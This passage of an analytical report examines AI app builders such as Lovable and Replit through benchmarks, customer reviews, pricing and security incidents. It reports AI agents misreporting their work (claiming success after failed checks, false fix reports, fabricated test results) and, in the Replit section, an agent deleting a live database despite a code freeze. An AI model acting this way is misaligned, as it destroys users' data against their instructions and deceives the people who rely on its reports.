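The models did best on the apps that hobbyists make and worst on internal tools for companies, the customers that could pay Lovable the most. Internal tools often have several kinds of user with different permissions, which gives a model more to get wrong. The hairdresser's site belongs in the bottom row if it takes deposits and sends confirmation emails, though seven apps is a small sample. Newer models have presumably raised all of these scores, but business tools could still score much lower than the overall 83.5%.

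A customer could notice most of the failures. Among failed workflows in apps that started, 47% failed because the model had left out a feature, and 20% because of problems with logins or user roles. Only 2% failed because the app stored the wrong data or handled an operation incorrectly. However, a browser agent finds only the faults that show up on the screen during its test. Tran and colleagues didn't assess the apps' security or code quality.

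Models that tested their own work more tended to score higher. The correlation between a model's score and how often it used the browser while building was 0.72, and it stayed the same after Tran and colleagues controlled for how long the model worked. GPT-5.2 used the browser almost three times as often as GPT-5.2-Codex and scored 53.5%, compared with 37.9%. This doesn't prove that testing caused the difference, since better models may also test more. But a hairdresser who asks Lovable's agent to test the site may well end up with a better site.

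Scores are much lower when the customer wants a more exact result. *VISTA* (Guo, Li et al., 2026) gave 14 coding systems complete visual designs for ten web apps and eight Android apps, with thousands of buttons, links and fields marked for testing. The systems were mostly professional tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. A system earned credit for each control that was in the right place and worked correctly. The best score was 0.553 out of 1 on the web apps and 0.378 on the Android apps.

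At least one control did nothing in 90.1% of the web apps that Guo and colleagues audited. But each design had about 325 marked controls on average, so nearly every app would have a dead control even if only 1% of controls failed. The average scores are more informative. The web apps scored 0.642 for placing controls correctly and 0.543 for making them work, so they generally looked more finished than they were.

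The systems also left out the required review of each page in 73% of runs, and in 8.3% they reported success after a check had failed. This matters more to the hairdresser than to a programmer, who has more ways to find out that a report is wrong.

GPT-6 Astra scores 77.5% on Vibe Code Bench but only 0.460 on VISTA's web apps. Much of the gap probably comes from how much each test specifies. Vibe Code Bench gives the model less than a page of specification and lets it choose the layout, while VISTA gives it a design with hundreds of marked controls to follow. A small business that will accept any reasonable booking page is much easier to satisfy than a company that wants an exact design reproduced.

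### Tests of the products themselves

The largest comparison of actual app builders is another paper titled *From Prompt to Product*, by Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2026). They gave the same 96 prompts to Replit, Bolt and Google's Firebase Studio in September 2025, which produced 288 apps. They then moved the apps to a common hosting service and asked members of the public to try them. After removing careless responses, they had 205 participants and 1,071 side-by-side comparisons in which both apps appeared on the screen.

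Participants reported seeing a page for about 65% of Bolt's apps and 68% of Replit's and Firebase's. Some of the rest may have failed because the researchers moved them off the builder's own hosting and had to add databases or access keys to some apps by hand. A customer who leaves an app on that hosting might avoid these failures.

When participants compared two apps, they trusted Firebase's more in 41% of its comparisons, Bolt's in 29% and Replit's in 23%. But when the same people rated each app alone, Firebase's scored lowest for ease of use, at 3.68 out of 5, against 3.81 for Bolt's and 3.85 for Replit's. Opinions that change this easily are a poor guide to whether an app works. Someone who tries a booking site for a few minutes can tell whether it looks trustworthy, but not whether it stored the booking correctly.

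The hosting company Quome paid for the study and employs most of its authors. It may also compete with the products in the test, since the paper's appendix refers to apps that Quome itself generated. The results are more than a year old, and the models behind these products have improved a great deal since. The results are therefore better evidence that app builders differ from one another than of which one to choose today.

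The case study by Mancas and Mancas is newer and much smaller. Cristina Mancas, a teacher with no programming experience, wanted an app to manage school trips. Her co-author Christian Mancas, a database specialist, added four technical requirements to her description. Google AI Studio built the app in about seven minutes.

The two of them then spent more than 24 hours testing the generated app. Christian Mancas built a comparable app by hand in about four hours, so the testing took about six times as long as an expert needed to write one. The comparison is a little unfair, because the hand-built app would need testing too, and researchers test more thoroughly than most customers would. Even so, the app took only seven minutes to generate, so nearly all of the work was in checking whether it was right.

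Google AI Studio's summary described the app as meeting every specified requirement and rule. The app did follow many of them, such as preventing the same child from being enrolled twice in a class, and its database design was good. But it enforced the limits on children's birth dates only when the user picked a date from the calendar. If the user typed the date instead, the app accepted birth dates in the future. It also let the testers move a trip to the year 1, and some of its tables had headings above the wrong columns.

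The teacher tested how the app behaved, and the specialist tested its database. So a person who can't code can find many faults, given enough time and a clear idea of what the app should do. Mancas and Mancas conclude that almost anybody can vibe code. One app is weak evidence for that, especially since a specialist helped with both the description and the tests, but it shows that a non-programmer can get something useful.

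Lipsanen and colleagues tried Lovable in a trial that aimed to build a web app for an online snack bar. One researcher interviewed the client, described the app to Lovable and had a hosted interface within a couple of prompts. The team then left it as a prototype and continued with other tools, because they thought Lovable restricted their technical choices and would make the app hard to move elsewhere later. The trial therefore doesn't show whether Lovable could have finished the app. The team's reasons for switching matter a lot to software engineers but probably less to a hairdresser, who has no other tools to switch to.

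### Changing an app for months

A salon's website changes often, as the hairdresser hires an assistant, raises prices, starts selling gift cards or closes on Mondays. Each change gives the agent another chance to break something that used to work. If each request had a 2% chance of doing that, the chance of getting through 50 requests without damage would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Vibe Code Bench ends when the first version is finished, so it doesn't measure the real percentage.

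Zhong and colleagues provide the best evidence. They found that adding features to a clean, stable version of each app was easier for models than building an app from scratch. When the models instead added features to apps they had built themselves, seven of the nine did worse than they had with the clean code, and complete failures became much more common. Mistakes in the earlier work cause the trouble, and the hairdresser's agent has to build on such mistakes.

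These results come from early-2026 models, and newer ones may be better at extending their own code. The 87.8% that Vaezipoor reports for May doesn't measure this, because it covers only apps built from scratch. So the evidence of rapid improvement mostly concerns the first version of an app, while a subscription business depends on customers who keep using and changing their apps.

The quality of the code gives some indication of how hard later changes will be. Da Mota and Gama (2026), in *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, gave one prompt to Lovable, v0 and Replit in May 2026, three times each. The prompt asked for an app where visitors to a nature park could report wildlife and safety problems. The researchers then ran SonarQube, a program that scans code for patterns that tend to cause trouble, on the nine apps. These are the totals for each product's three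 apps:

| Product | Lines of code | Issues found | Estimated time to fix them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | 17,081 | 390 | 63 hours |
| v0 | 27,583 | 254 | 16 hours |
| Replit | 48,411 | 463 | 28 hours |

Lovable wrote the least code, but its issues would take the longest to fix. More than half of that time would be spent replacing outdated functions, which still work but might stop after an update. About 60% of the lines in Replit's apps were duplicates. Duplicated code makes changes riskier, because an agent may correct a deposit amount in one place and miss it in another.

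Nine apps from free accounts can't support a ranking of the app builders. One of Lovable's three apps had 59 issues while the other two had 164 and 167, though all three came from the same prompt. Da Mota and Gama also cite earlier research in which programmers fixed only 13% of the issues SonarQube found, which suggests that many of them don't matter much. The study didn't check whether the apps worked. A scan of the code can also miss serious security problems such as CVE-2025-48757, a flaw that exposed user data in more than 170 Lovable apps.

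Other researchers are starting to test what happens after the first version. Snorkel AI, a company that works on AI data and evaluation, argues that even a small change to AI-written code can require rewriting the whole thing, a major weakness that single-round tests miss. Islam, Ali and colleagues make a similar criticism of existing benchmarks in *VibeSWEBench*, and their own benchmark includes adding features and repairing bugs.

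Automatic tests can also make changes safer, even without a better model. Before continuing with the snack bar app, Lipsanen and colleagues had an AI turn the client's requirements into 175 automatic tests. A coding agent then had to pass the relevant tests before it could move on to the next part of the app. With this system, 9% of the researcher's prompts were about faults the researcher had noticed, compared with 52% when another researcher built the same app by prompting an agent without it.

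This was a small, unfinished project with one person using each method, and the team was testing its own invention. But it used models that are now well out of date, so the idea doesn't depend on a capability leap. Lovable could build something similar into its harness, and each change to the hairdresser's site would then have to pass the tests from all earlier changes. The hairdresser would still have to think to specify that clients should pay the deposit only once.

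## What customer complaints show

Most controlled tests end with an app's first version, but customers keep using and changing their apps for months, with their own money. Thousands have described the experience on review sites and forums. Their accounts are less rigorous than benchmarks, but they cover billing and refund requests as well as code.

### High ratings and angry forums

Published ratings of the best-known app builders are mostly high. On G2, a site for business software reviews, Lovable averaged 4.6 out of 5 from 282 reviews in June 2026, and Replit averaged 4.5 from 358, according to the site's *Lovable Reviews* and *Replit Reviews*. In Gartner's *Replit Reviews and Ratings*, 25 of 26 people gave Replit four or five stars, and nobody gave it one or two. Lovable's iPhone app averaged 4.8 from 2,839 ratings by November 2026, according to *Lovable Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*.

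Some average ratings come from very few reviews. Bolt averages 4.5 from 43 reviews in Product Hunt's *bolt.new Reviews* but 3.1 from only six in G2's *Bolt.new Reviews*. One new five-star review on G2 would raise that average to almost 3.4.

Kimola's *Consumer Insights on Lovable AI App Builder Platform* covers more sites. Kimola collected over 1,800 comments about Lovable from Google Play, the App Store, Product Hunt, Trustpilot and G2, and used AI to class 75% as positive and 22% as negative. The report also advertises Kimola's review-analysis software, but Kimola has no obvious reason to make Lovable look good or bad. A bigger problem is that many reviews are mixed, and a five-star review that complains about credits could go in either class.

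The mood is much worse on Replit's own forum. In September 2025, soon after Replit released Agent 3, a new version of its agent, a forum member named Steve had ChatGPT summarize 26 recent posts. *Summary of Replit issues* (Steve, 2025) counts more than 15 users with sharply higher bills and more than 10 whose sessions kept crashing or stopping with errors. It also counts over 20 negative opinions of Agent 3 and two positive ones. But Steve had picked posts that raised concerns, so that ratio is weak evidence of what Replit's customers in general think.

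App Builder Guides, a website that ranks app builders, drew on 190 Reddit threads, mostly from February 2025 to February 2026. Pricing was the most common problem, and in eight threads users described using up credits on attempts to fix bugs. However, the site found its threads by searching for phrases such as "Bubble problems" and "FlutterFlow pricing", which name two competing app builders. It was therefore bound to find complaints, many of them about prices. It also repeatedly recommends Adalo, another competitor. Collections like these help identify what goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

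Satisfied customers can be just as specific. One Product Hunt reviewer built nine products with Lovable in a year. Six had users other than the reviewer, and two made a profit from business customers. The reviewer spent about $2,000 but complained that projects go off course once they become complex. A Replit reviewer on Apple's App Store started with a calculator for one industry and had added receipts and profit-and-loss reports after about five hours.

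The most enthusiastic account is Asplund's interview, *Chief AI Officer at GenAIPI on building a million-dollar business with Replit*. A founder who doesn't code launched the first version in three days for $140, and estimated that a traditional team would have needed 12 to 18 months and $2 million to $3 million. That estimate sounds high for a first version, but even if it is ten times too high, the founder paid far less than a traditional team would have cost.

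### What goes wrong

In June 2026 a reviewer on G2 gave Replit zero stars after trying to build a basic app for dog boarding. After a week and more than $60, the basic features still didn't work. The agent kept promising to fix its mistakes, and every attempt used more credits.

A better model would probably resolve this complaint. Dog boarding needs much the same features as the hairdresser's site, and the best models now pass most of the tests for apps of that kind. But a different product might have been enough. Bunch (2025), in *Replit isnt ready for Production but great Marketing*, gave Replit 1 out of 10 after a failed attempt at a web app that August. Bunch then found Lovable much more competent and stayed with it, without waiting for a better generation of AI.

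Other customers get a working app and then lose parts of it. In May 2026 a Lovable user with no programming background told G2 that the longer you work on something, the more likely a new feature is to break an old one. Even skilled developers who came to help struggled to find what Lovable had changed. A Replit customer quoted in Sacra's *Trust and Cost Predictability in AI Platforms* said that the agent got most of the way quickly, then created new bugs while fixing old ones. Årneby asked Replit's agent to restore the previous night's code and got a two-week-old backup. The agent then reported that it had not changed anything.

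These accounts fit the finding by Zhong and colleagues that models do worse when they build on their own earlier code. Kimola also found that customers were happiest at the start of a project and ran into trouble when they connected a database, added features or maintained a published app. Better models would help, but so would ordinary software work, such as setting up a separate database for testing, which programmers did long before AI could write code. The same Lovable user complained that there wasn't one, so one team member could publish another's unfinished changes and break a product that people had paid for.

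Customers who complain about broken features may still like the product. A software engineer wrote in a G2 review that a small change in Replit sometimes affected parts of the app it should not have touched, but still gave the product 4.5 stars.

In G2 reviews, customers mention cost more often than poor code. Of the 282 Lovable reviews, 40 mention that minor corrections use up credits, and 11 mention poor coding. Of the 358 Replit reviews, 68 mention its expense, 53 mention how fast credits run out, and 29 mention poor coding. The two subjects overlap, because a customer who can't read code may notice a bad fix mainly because they were charged for it. One member of Replit's forum paid $4.16 for 41 minutes of work that failed, according to Steve's thread. A Bolt user on Product Hunt, otherwise pleased with the product, guessed that errors had used up half the tokens they had bought.

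An app builder could end this complaint by charging only for work that succeeds, but that would be expensive. Acorn, the invented app builder, takes in $250,000 a month and pays $125,000 for AI models and hosting. If all of its revenue comes from credits and half of them go on failed attempts, making those attempts free would cut its revenue to $125,000 and its gross margin from 50% to zero. If a fifth of credits went on failures, the margin would fall to about 38%. With a model that fails less often, Acorn could stop charging for failures without losing money, so complaints about credits are partly about capability.

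Some complaints are about pricing rather than what the model can do. In *Agent 3 Cost*, a member of Replit's forum objected that Replit charged for a trivial correction as if it were a long job involving several agents. A better model would make the same correction, perhaps at the same minimum price.

Some customers are furious with the company even though they are happy with its AI. A small-business director gave Replit 1.5 stars on G2, despite finding its AI "really good at understanding the issue and resolving it". The director had bought an annual plan at $250 a month, expecting to be able to use the year's credits at any time. Replit issues them monthly, so the director paid extra during the busy months and must keep paying until April 2027 for credits that will mostly go unused. The director had spent more than $5,000, and Replit offered $100 in credit.

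Other billing complaints are more serious. Vinicius reported that Replit suspended a live business before the payment deadline it had displayed, and that customers then asked for refunds. In *Lost 18.6M Tokens*, Ismaeil described a Bolt balance that dropped from 18.6 million tokens to 670,000, and said support hadn't fixed it after five hours. A better model wouldn't have prevented either problem. Both accounts give only the customer's side, but complaints about support are common. When Kimola sorted the underlying causes of users' problems, support and customer service was the largest group, at 25%.

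The companies sometimes compensate customers. In its July 2025 *Effort-Based Pricing Recap*, Replit apologized for a charging error, refunded the affected customers and gave $10 in credits to active members who had been using its new pricing. A Replit employee also offered to help Årneby recover the lost code. Lovable's *Credits Wasted / Used Without Consent* says the company may return credits lost in an outage. Bolt doesn't refund subscriptions. Replit's *Billing and refunds* advises customers to set a spending limit, use a cheaper mode for everyday work and contact support before disputing a charge with their bank, because a dispute can lock the account.

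Customers who want to leave can find it hard. A member of Replit's forum, who was paying more and more while working code broke, asked how others planned to move without losing months of work. Another member had been unable to connect a project to GitHub, the site where programmers store code, for two weeks. DevTools Review's *AI App Builder vs AI Coding Tool (2026)* (2026) found that Lovable and v0 let customers copy their code to GitHub on free plans, while Base44 requires a $40 plan and Emergent, another app builder, a $20 one. Copying the code is often not enough. An internal tool on Replit may also depend on Replit's logins, storage and scheduled jobs, and Sacra points out that the customer would have to rebuild these elsewhere.

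Better models probably make it easier for customers to leave an app builder, since an agent could do much of the work of rebuilding their apps elsewhere. That would resolve the complaint about how hard it is to leave, but the app builder could lose revenue, some of which may now come from customers who would leave if they could.

### Why repairs go in circles

Many of the angriest customers describe spending hours with an agent that keeps fixing one thing and breaking another. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen even when the agent succeeds most of the time.

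Suppose an app has one bug. Each paid attempt has a 0.7 chance of fixing a bug and, separately, a 0.3 chance of adding one. On average, an attempt removes 0.7 bugs and adds 0.3, so the number of bugs falls by 0.4. Clearing the app therefore takes an average of 1 / 0.4, or 2.5 attempts. In general,

average attempts = 1 / (chance of fixing a bug − chance of adding one)

In this table, the chance of fixing a bug stays at 0.7 and only the chance of adding one changes. The last column is for a customer who notices whenever an attempt makes the app worse and goes back to the previous version.

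| Chance of adding a bug | Average attempts | Customers finished within three attempts | Average attempts when the customer undoes damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 80% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 63% | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 53% | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | no finite average | 41% | 4.8 |

The hairdresser's five attempts to fix the double deposit would be average for an agent with a 0.5 chance of adding a bug on each attempt. If that chance were 0.7, every customer with unlimited patience and money would eventually finish, but some would take so long that the average number of attempts would be infinite. If the agent adds bugs faster than it fixes them, some customers would never finish. With a 0.6 chance of fixing a bug and a 0.7 chance of adding one, 36% would never finish.

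Averages don't show how unevenly problems are spread among customers. When the chance of adding a bug is 0.6, about half of customers finish within three attempts and may well leave a good review. About 4% need more than 50 attempts, if they don't give up first. The same agent can therefore have an average rating of 4.5 and a forum full of customers who feel cheated, even if the reviews and complaints are all honest.

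A typical small Lovable request costs about 30 cents, so 50 attempts cost $15. Attempts on other app builders can cost far more. In *Replit are listening* (Steve), a forum member describes paying $8 for a 15-minute run that produced a feature that didn't work. At that price, 50 attempts would cost $400.

Suppose a slightly better model raises the chance of fixing a bug from 0.7 to 0.75 and lowers the chance of adding one from 0.6 to 0.5. The average number of attempts falls from 10 to 4, and the share of customers who need more than 50 falls from about 4% to about 0.1%. Both changes would look small on a benchmark, but together they would remove nearly all of the worst cases, which probably produce a large share of the complaints. Continued progress could therefore make complaints much rarer without a leap in capability.

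Customers can also improve the odds. One reviewer of Lovable on AWS's marketplace got better results after switching to very small requests. The table's last column suggests that going back to an earlier version helps even more and keeps the average finite when the agent adds bugs as fast as it fixes them.

But customers can only undo damage they notice. The hairdresser will see that a button has vanished but may not notice that the site has stopped storing phone numbers. The model also leaves out the effect Zhong and colleagues measured. If old mistakes make new ones more likely, an agent's chance of adding a bug rises as the loop goes on, and long loops get even longer.

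### How many customers are unhappy

Angry customers have more reason to write a review than customers whose booking site works. Suppose an app builder has 1,600 customers, of whom 100 are unhappy. If 40% of the unhappy customers post a review and 4% of the others do, the app builder receives 40 negative reviews and 60 positive ones. So 40% of its reviews are negative, although only about 6% of its customers are unhappy.

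Reviews can also understate customers' problems. A company can choose when to invite reviews, for example just after a customer publishes a first app, before most of the later problems have appeared. If the invitations make satisfied customers three times as likely to post as unhappy ones, the share of negative reviews will be lower than the share of unhappy customers.

In Kimola's sample, 22% of comments were negative and 75% were positive. If unhappy customers were ten times as likely to post as satisfied ones, about 3% of customers would be unhappy, but if satisfied customers were three times as likely to post, the share would be about 47%. The sample mixes sites where people go to complain with sites where vendors may ask for reviews, so either bias could dominate.

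Reviews also leave out people who try a product, get bored or stuck, and leave without posting anything. The company loses as much revenue when they leave as when someone leaves after writing an angry post. Reviews also leave out faults that customers haven't found. If the hairdresser's site lets strangers see clients' phone numbers, the hairdresser may not know and may still give Lovable five stars.

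Success stories are skewed towards good outcomes, as forum posts are towards bad ones. In *You (Still) Can’t Vibe-Code a Product*, Brodzinski (2026) went back to three companies that had received publicity for fast growth with Lovable. One of them, Quicktables, had reported €90,000 of ARR after two months and has since been sold "with no fanfare". Brodzinski had a position to defend, having argued a year earlier that nobody could vibe-code a real product. Still, the first weeks or months are a poor guide to whether a company's software will last or a customer will stay satisfied.

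### Complaints before and after the 2026 models

The models of 2026 build much better apps than those of 2025. If poor models caused most complaints, the complaints should have become rarer.

Replit's average rating on G2 hasn't clearly moved. It was 4.5 around December 2025 (225 reviews), in about April 2026 (335 reviews) and in June (358 reviews). Allowing for rounding, the 133 reviews added between December and June must have averaged between about 4.3 and 4.7, so customers could have become slightly happier or slightly less happy. The comparison also ends before some of the biggest improvements. Lovable, for example, didn't offer Claude Opus 5.5 until September.

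Repair loops continued into 2026. In *Urgent*, a refund request, a customer of Antigravity, Google's AI coding platform, describes spending three hours and all their credits on a problem that should have taken five minutes. The customer tried Claude and then Gemini 3.1, and both kept reporting that they had fixed it. Antigravity isn't an app builder in the sense used here, but it relies on the same kinds of models. In another refund request, *URGENT*, a customer says that a month of work with Antigravity used up their whole credit allowance and broke a product that was ready to sell.

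By September 2026 the balance may have started to shift. The AI Downside's *'A Real Lesson in How Not to Treat Your Customers'* (2026) collected comments about AI coding tools from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Users mainly complained that companies had changed limits and prices after people had paid, rather than that the AI couldn't code. Some still complained of agents that reported a job as finished when it wasn't. The AI Downside is a blog about the drawbacks of AI, so it had no reason to play down technical failures. But the article covered only a couple of days of posts, and programmers can fix problems that the hairdresser couldn't.

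Among 143 App Store reviews from late April to early November 2026, *Lovable Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* found 10 low-rated ones that mentioned bugs or crashes and 9 that mentioned cost. These latest figures don't show whether complaints have become more common, because there is no matching count from 2025. A crash in the phone app may also have nothing to do with the code that Lovable generates.

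Replit's experience with Agent 3 suggests that an upgrade can increase complaints, because a more capable agent can run up larger bills when it makes mistakes. Many users said they were charged 5 to 20 times as much as before for similar work. After a call with a Replit employee, one user, Steve, reported that a core problem seemed to be that Agent 3 was rewriting the previous agent's code. Other users replied that apps they had started from scratch with Agent 3 weren't going well either.

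Companies change their prices as well as their models, which makes it harder to compare complaints from before and after a new model. According to Replit, customers on its Core and Pro plans can now do everyday work at no extra cost within an allowance, and they must confirm before any paid work starts. If complaints about surprise bills have fallen since, those rules may explain more of the drop than better AI does. Customers' ambitions change too, so someone whose first app went well may try a harder one and fail just as often, even with a much better model.

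### From a complaint to a valuation

These complaints don't by themselves show that a company needs a leap in AI capability to be worth billions. For that to follow, there would have to be enough unhappy customers to matter, and they would have to leave or cost more to serve than they pay. The AI would have to be the reason they are unhappy, and ordinary improvements would have to be too small to satisfy them. The valuation would also have to depend on money from these customers or people like them.

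Reviews can't establish even the first of these. In Kimola's analysis, 22% of comments were negative, and unreliable AI accounted for 37% of the frustrations it sorted. If the same shares applied to Lovable's customers, roughly 8% would be unhappy because of unreliable AI. A one-time loss of those customers would cut Lovable's ARR from $600 million to about $550 million, and a company growing this fast could soon replace that revenue. If Lovable instead lost 8% of its customers every month, only about 37% of today's customers would remain after a year.

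Some customers who complain stop spending. In *Who is going to pay $5 or more per prompt!?*, a member of Replit's forum wrote that they had paused all new development and were doing only basic maintenance until Replit changed its prices. Many others stay. The reviewer who spent $2,000 on nine products with Lovable complained about bugs, cost and support, but still called it the best tool available. A complaint from someone who keeps paying is evidence of demand, because they want the product enough to put up with its faults.

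Complaints about support, refunds and annual contracts are bad for a valuation, but a better model would do little to reduce them. The companies could hire more support staff or write fairer terms. Making it hard for customers to leave protects revenue for now, but it gives them a reason to choose a rival next time.

Complaints about failed tasks, broken features and the credits spent on both support the view that app builders need better AI. They don't show that the companies need a leap in capability, because the repair arithmetic suggests that small improvements could prevent most of the worst loops. Better testing tools and separate test databases would also help, and app builders can add those themselves.

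Some customers complain that agents report fixes they haven't made. This complaint comes closest to supporting the case for a leap, because customers who can't read the code often have to rely on the agent's report. Shorter loops don't solve the problem, since an agent that is wrong once in a hundred repairs can still leave a serious fault that nobody notices. For these customers to trust the result without an expert, the product has to be reliable without supervision.

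Lovable's present revenue doesn't seem to depend on customers trusting its output without checking it, since they already pay while complaining that they have to check everything. The investors who put money in in August would need customers to have that trust if their return depends on large companies letting people who can't code run important systems. The complaints are decent evidence that the product wasn't ready for that in mid-2026. But most come from founders, freelancers and small firms, so they are much weaker evidence of what a large company with its own engineers would accept.

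## Security holes and lost data

Customers rarely complain about security holes, because an app with one can look and work normally. According to Stan, Lovable says 80% of the people who build with it are non-technical, so most of them wouldn't know where to look. We know about these failures mainly from security researchers and a few accidents too big to miss.

### How an app can look finished while its data is open

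On many Lovable sites, the page in the visitor's browser fetches data directly from a Supabase database. It sends a key that anyone can read, which is safe as long as the database itself decides what each visitor may see. The database does this with row-level security, a set of rules that it checks against every row of a table. If each row is a booking, the hairdresser's site needs a rule like this:

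`auth.uid() = user_id`

It lets clients see a booking only if their login ID matches the ID stored with it.

Suppose the agent never writes the rule. When a client logs in, the page requests that client's bookings from the database, and the right ones appear. The hairdresser can test the site with several accounts and find nothing wrong. But a stranger can copy the page's request, change it to cover every booking, and get the whole table. A test that clicks through the site, as Vibe Code Bench does, would also miss the flaw.

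A rule can also protect nothing, as with `USING (true)`, which lets everyone read every row. Rules apply to whole rows, so a table that keeps a stylist's public name next to their bank details will show both or neither. Palmer (2025), in *CVE-2025-48757*, recommends putting private details in a separate table.

### The 170 exposed Lovable apps

On March 20, 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked at Replit, was looking at Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. He got the site's whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses, by changing one request. Palmer writes in his *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) that Lovable denied the problem on Twitter, then deleted its posts and the site.

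Palmer and a Replit colleague, Kody Low, then checked whether Linkable was unusual. They got the full list of projects in Lovable's public showcase because the showcase's own database lacked row-level security. Their script opened each project's home page, recorded the requests the page made and tried changing them to ask for all the data. By the next day it had found 303 open endpoints (addresses that return data) in 170 of 1,645 projects, or about 10%. The data included names, phone numbers, payment details and the secret keys that let an app use paid services.

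The script did not log in or go beyond the home page, so it probably missed some exposed projects. It may also have counted some data that owners meant to publish. Replit competes with Lovable, which gave Palmer and Low a reason to publicize the flaw. But an engineer at Palantir found the flaw independently in April and posted about extracting people's debts and home addresses.

Lovable acknowledged Palmer's email but, he says, never answered it. On April 24 it released a security scan, but according to Palmer the scan checked only whether a table had any rule, so a table with the rule `USING (true)` would have passed. A month later he went back to Linkable, which had returned as a paid site that a Lovable employee maintained. When he removed the part of the request that identified him as a logged-in user, the database let him read and write freely, and he added a record that listed him as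 having paid.

Palmer published the flaw on May 29 as CVE-2025-48757 in the public catalogue of known security flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. It records that Lovable disputes the entry on the grounds that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application".

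Most of Lovable's customers can't secure their own apps, even if Lovable is right that they agreed to do so. The hairdresser doesn't know the rule exists, and a site run by Lovable's own employee was still open two months after Palmer's report. Lovable's agent sets up the tables, so the company is in a much better position to make them safe.

A safer default would have prevented many of these cases without a better model. In 2025 Supabase turned on row-level security automatically for tables made in its dashboard's table editor, but not for tables made with written commands, which is presumably how an agent makes them. Since October 30, 2026, Supabase no longer opens new tables to outside requests by default, according to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page that sells a security scanner. If the agent now fails to set permissions, the booking page should come up empty,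 and the hairdresser will notice and ask for a repair. But existing tables keep their old access, so the change doesn't protect sites already online.

### Lovable's own mistakes in 2026

The flaw that became public in April 2026 was in Lovable's platform rather than in its customers' apps. Lovable's servers checked that a visitor had an account but not that the project belonged to them, so anyone with a free account could read other people's public projects, including their source code and conversations with the agent. Some of that code contained database passwords. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reported that one affected project, from a Danish nonprofit, held real people's names, job titles and payment IDs.

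Lovable had been closing off this access. It gave free users private projects in May 2025 and made projects private by default that December, according to CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility*. In a statement quoted by The Stack, Lovable admitted that in February 2026 it accidentally reopened access to the chats on public projects while reorganizing its permission system.

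SoftwareSeni's *Lovable's 48-Day Exposure and the 6.6 Billion Dollar BOLA Vulnerability* dates the mistake to February 3. Outsiders reported it on February 22 and March 3 through HackerOne, which handles such reports for Lovable, but HackerOne closed the reports without passing them on. Lovable added ownership checks, but only for new projects. When one researcher tested two projects by the same developer, Lovable's servers blocked access to the new one but returned all the code of the older one. The researcher went public on April 20, after 76 days of exposure, and Lovable fixed the problem within two hours.

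Lovable first said that it "did not suffer a data breach" and called the exposure intentional. It then blamed its documentation and HackerOne before partly apologizing. Improving the model that writes customers' apps would not have helped. An automatic test that logs in as one user and tries to open another user's project would have caught the mistake on the first day, and someone at Lovable needed to read the reports.

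A case from February more clearly involves generated code. Taimur Khan, an entrepreneur, found 16 flaws in one educational app that Lovable had featured on its Discover page. The worst was a reversed login check, which gave anonymous visitors full access and blocked logged-in users. The Next Web reported that the app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts, and that Lovable's support team closed Khan's ticket without a reply. A better model might have written the check correctly, but the stranger test would also have caught the error.

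In September, Lovable's technical chief, Fabian Hedin, described a wider problem (Constantin, 2026, *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'*). He said older no-code tools allowed more deterministic guardrails. Those tools give people a fixed set of parts, so the maker can build a permission check into each one. An agent can write any code, including code that skips the check. Hedin also pointed out that anyone who can edit an app indirectly gets access to its data. If a holiday-request tool can read the payroll database, for example, any colleague who can edit the tool could ask the agent to show everyone's salary. Lovable helps its large customers with this risk, but small businesses have to think of it themselves.

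### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit. He had been working with the agent for nine days, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent deleted the live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant that it wasn't supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

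When Lemkin pressed it, the agent wrote that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment" and "panicked", Tom's Hardware reported. This explains very little, because a model's account of its own motives is only more generated text. The agent's other false reports could have done more harm. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists fabricated test results, fake data and an incorrect claim that Lemkin couldn't undo the deletion.

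The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that restores an earlier version of an app and its database. Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, tried the rollback and got his data back, according to the engineer Jack Vanlightly. A customer who trusted the agent might not have tried it.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responded that the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones, and promised a planning mode in which customers could talk to the agent without letting it change their code. Both are ordinary engineering. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a chat, which the agent could fail to follow. If Replit had removed the agent's permission to write to the live database, the model could not have deleted it by mistake.

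A better model would follow such instructions more often, but customers would still need backups. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes the database in one project out of 100,000. Lovable's customers start about 1.2 million projects a week, so about 12 of each week's new projects would lose their data. A backup and an obvious restore button would let those customers recover in an afternoon instead of losing their businesses.

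### How common the holes are

Security companies ran the largest searches of 2026. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported that Red Access, an Israeli firm, searched for publicly accessible apps and files made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and the hosting company Netlify. Cornelißen's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) described a search by Crissy Field, a Hamburg firm that worked with the newspaper Handelsblatt. Crissy Field found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public archive of the web and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. A third company, UpGuard, requested a table called "users" from about 300,000 sites that use Supabase, whether or not AI had built them. Abbi Labs summarizes the results.

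The most thorough study is *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), an academic paper, although one of its three authors works at Microsoft, which sells security products. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source apps made almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable and picked 200 at random from the web apps that were online. AI auditors searched the code of these 200 for flaws, and another agent tried harmless attacks on the live sites. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 1,287 flaws that remained and confirmed 1,186.

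| Search | What it covered | Result | Security company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer and Low, March 2025 | 1,645 showcased Lovable projects | 170 (10%) returned data they shouldn't | No, but employees of a rival |
| Red Access, in Axios | 380,000 public apps and files | About 5,000 (1.3%) held sensitive company data | Yes |
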